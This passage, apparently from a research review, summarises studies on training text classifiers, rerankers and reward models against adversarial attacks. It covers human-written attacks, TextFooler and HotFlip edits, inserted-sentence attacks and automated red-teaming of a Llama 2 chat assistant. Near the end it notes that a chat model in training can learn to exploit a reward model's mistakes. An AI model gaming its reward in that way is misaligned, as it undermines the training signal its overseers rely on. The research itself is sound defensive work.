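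It is odd that examples with so many wrong labels helped at all. Perhaps T5 learned which words and phrases crowdworkers often used with each label, and the classifier benefited because later crowdworkers wrote in similar ways. Some of the gain would then come from patterns in the crowdworkers' wording, not from better reasoning about the passages. The improved classifiers also did worse on the ordinary entailment tests, which is consistent with this explanation.

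The hate-speech results are weaker. Sinha and colleagues measured them by AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen hateful message higher than a harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Imitating second-round attacks raised the AUC on that round from 0.76 to 0.84 with direct imitation and to 0.83 with ICE. ICE also raised it from 0.78 to 0.80 on the third round and from 0.77 to 0.79 on the fourth, but these gains are about the size of the standard errors. Direct imitation slightly lowered the AUC on both of those rounds. TextFooler's edits raised the AUC on the second round to 0.78, perhaps because people had made half of that dataset by lightly editing other messages, but they didn't help on later rounds.

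A developer would still need a fair number of human attacks to imitate. With about 1,000, direct imitation beat the original classifier on the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, scoring 36.5% and 36.1%, but did slightly worse on the first. With 500, it beat the original only on the third round.

Sinha and colleagues tested the improved classifiers on later attacks that people had written to fool other models. The results show better resistance to those kinds of attack, but an attacker who could test new sentences on the improved classifiers might find different weaknesses.

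### Training on human attacks

If human attacks make better training data than edits, developers could collect more of them. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested how training on such attacks affects a model's performance on ordinary questions. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions either to fool a model or without a model present. Both groups saw passages from the same pool, wrote five questions per passage and received the same basic pay, but those trying to fool the model also earned a bonus for each question that succeeded.

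The researchers then built three training sets of 11,330 questions each, with the same number of questions per passage. The first contained only questions that had fooled a BERT model. The second was a random sample of the same writers' questions, whether or not they had fooled BERT, and the third contained questions by people who had no model to fool. The table shows the percentage of questions RoBERTa answered exactly right after training on each set.

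| Test questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a random selection by the same writers | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions that fooled BERT | 49.2 | 48.0 | 42.9 |
| Human attacks on RoBERTa, from an earlier project | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP, also written to fool a model | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD, about Wikipedia passages | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
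| NewsQA, about news stories | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA, trivia | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

Training on attacks helped with other attacks but usually hurt performance on ordinary questions from other sources. BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on attacks. Adding the attacks to BERT's original training data, instead of training on them alone, reduced this disadvantage but did not remove it.

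One reason is that people trying to fool a model write an unusual mix of questions. In the test set of questions that fooled BERT, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 in the ordinary set of the same size. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that writers learned to avoid questions about dates because BERT was good at them.

The random selection usually gave better results than the questions that had fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model affects the data more than succeeding does. Wrong official answers may also explain part of the difference, since they are more common among questions that a model fails, and other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

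#### Twenty rounds instead of one

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that a single round of attacks covers too few weaknesses. They ran 20 rounds of an entailment task about ten paragraphs, with 550 new sentences per round. One group of crowdworkers wrote without a model, another attacked a fixed model, and a third attacked a model retrained after every round. At least three other workers checked each sentence's label.

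To test the models, the researchers and five other experts wrote about 1,000 sentences on the same paragraphs without trying to fool any particular model. After the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary sentences did best. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against the updated target was ahead, with 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary sentences, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for that model. People scored 93.2%.

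Attacks on the updated model were longer, more varied and more complex than ordinary sentences, and their labels were harder to predict from the sentence alone. A program that was not given the paragraph predicted the label correctly for 69.7% of these attacks and 75.4% of ordinary sentences. Harder and more varied examples may take longer to learn from, which could explain the slow start.

The attacks cost about twice as much per example to collect, and their benefit did not extend to other paragraphs. On two standard entailment tests, all three methods gave similar results, and none clearly improved on the starting model. This makes the findings easier to reconcile with Kaushik and colleagues' results. Many rounds of attacks can improve a model's performance on the material they cover, even on questions not written as attacks, without improving it on unfamiliar material.

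#### Later attackers

Crowdworkers in the 20-round experiment fooled the updated model less often as the rounds went on, while their success against the unchanged model stayed roughly constant. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) reports a test with new attackers, which Sinha and colleagues' study lacked. Its system used a small set of human-written attacks to generate many more questions and answers, which it then filtered or relabelled. New crowdworkers fooled a model trained with this data 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for a model trained without it.

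The larger training set also improved the model on 9 of 12 ordinary datasets. This doesn't contradict Kaushik and colleagues, who compared attacks with an equal number of ordinary questions. Here the comparison model had no synthetic questions, so some of the improvement may come from having more data.

A program can sometimes keep finding new attacks no matter how often the target trains on old ones. Dunn and colleagues repeatedly trained an image classifier on 80,000 of their generator's pictures until it classified nearly all of them correctly, and then let the generator train again. Even after 30 rounds, the retrained generator could fool the classifier with more than 80% of its pictures. Crowdworkers get much less practice against each version of a model, so their falling success rates may overstate how well the model would resist a persistent program.

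### Evidence from large language models

Most of this evidence comes from BERT and other classifiers that are years old. Few studies test large language models directly, and the recent ones below use small models.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested models that score texts. A reranker, built on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, scores how relevant passages are to a search. A reward model, built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, scores a chat assistant's replies so that the assistant can learn from the scores.

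They trained versions of each model on different attacks. Some attacks edited the existing text, with simple changes to characters and words or with word swaps chosen by HotFlip's gradient method. Others inserted new text, such as an unrelated sentence, into a passage or reply. The combined training used all of these, along with small changes to the numbers that represent words.

A HotFlip attack succeeded if it made an irrelevant passage rank first or a worse reply outscore a better one. An attack that inserted an unrelated sentence into a good text succeeded if it raised the text's score at all. The table gives the success rates.

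| Model | Attacks used in training | HotFlip word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | None | 97.9% | 21.1% |
| Reranker | HotFlip word swaps | 88.3% | 21.8% |
| Reranker | Inserted text | 100% | 0.2% |
| Reranker | Combined | 94.5% | 0.3% |
| Reward model | None | 95.3% | 2.3% |
| Reward model | HotFlip word swaps | 68.3% | 2.0% |
| Reward model | Inserted text | 92.0% | 0.03% |
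| Reward model | Combined | 64.7% | 0.03% |

Training on word swaps gave almost no protection against inserted sentences. Training on inserted text slightly helped the reward model against word swaps but made the reranker more vulnerable to them. The combined training gave the broadest protection. Word swaps still succeeded often, partly because each attack could make up to 512 rounds of edits. That many swaps might also have made an irrelevant passage relevant, in which case a higher score would be correct.

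This test inserts a new sentence into existing text, so it is closer to Jia and Liang's distracting sentences than to attacks written from scratch. Tamber and colleagues also ran an experiment with completely new texts, in which they used reward models to train a Llama chat model with 8 billion parameters. During such training, the chat model writes the replies and can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, much as an attacker would.

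An LLM judge preferred the chat model trained with a robust reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and the one trained with an ordinary reward model in 42.6%. The rest were ties. With a setting that kept the chat model closer to its starting point, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The robust reward model had received the combined training, so the small improvement can't be attributed to edits alone.

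*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes an automated red-teaming method that wrote new attack prompts for a chat assistant, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Training on these prompts made the model more resistant to adversarial prompts without reducing its general abilities. The same method wrote the follow-up attacks, so the results don't show how the model would handle a different attacker.
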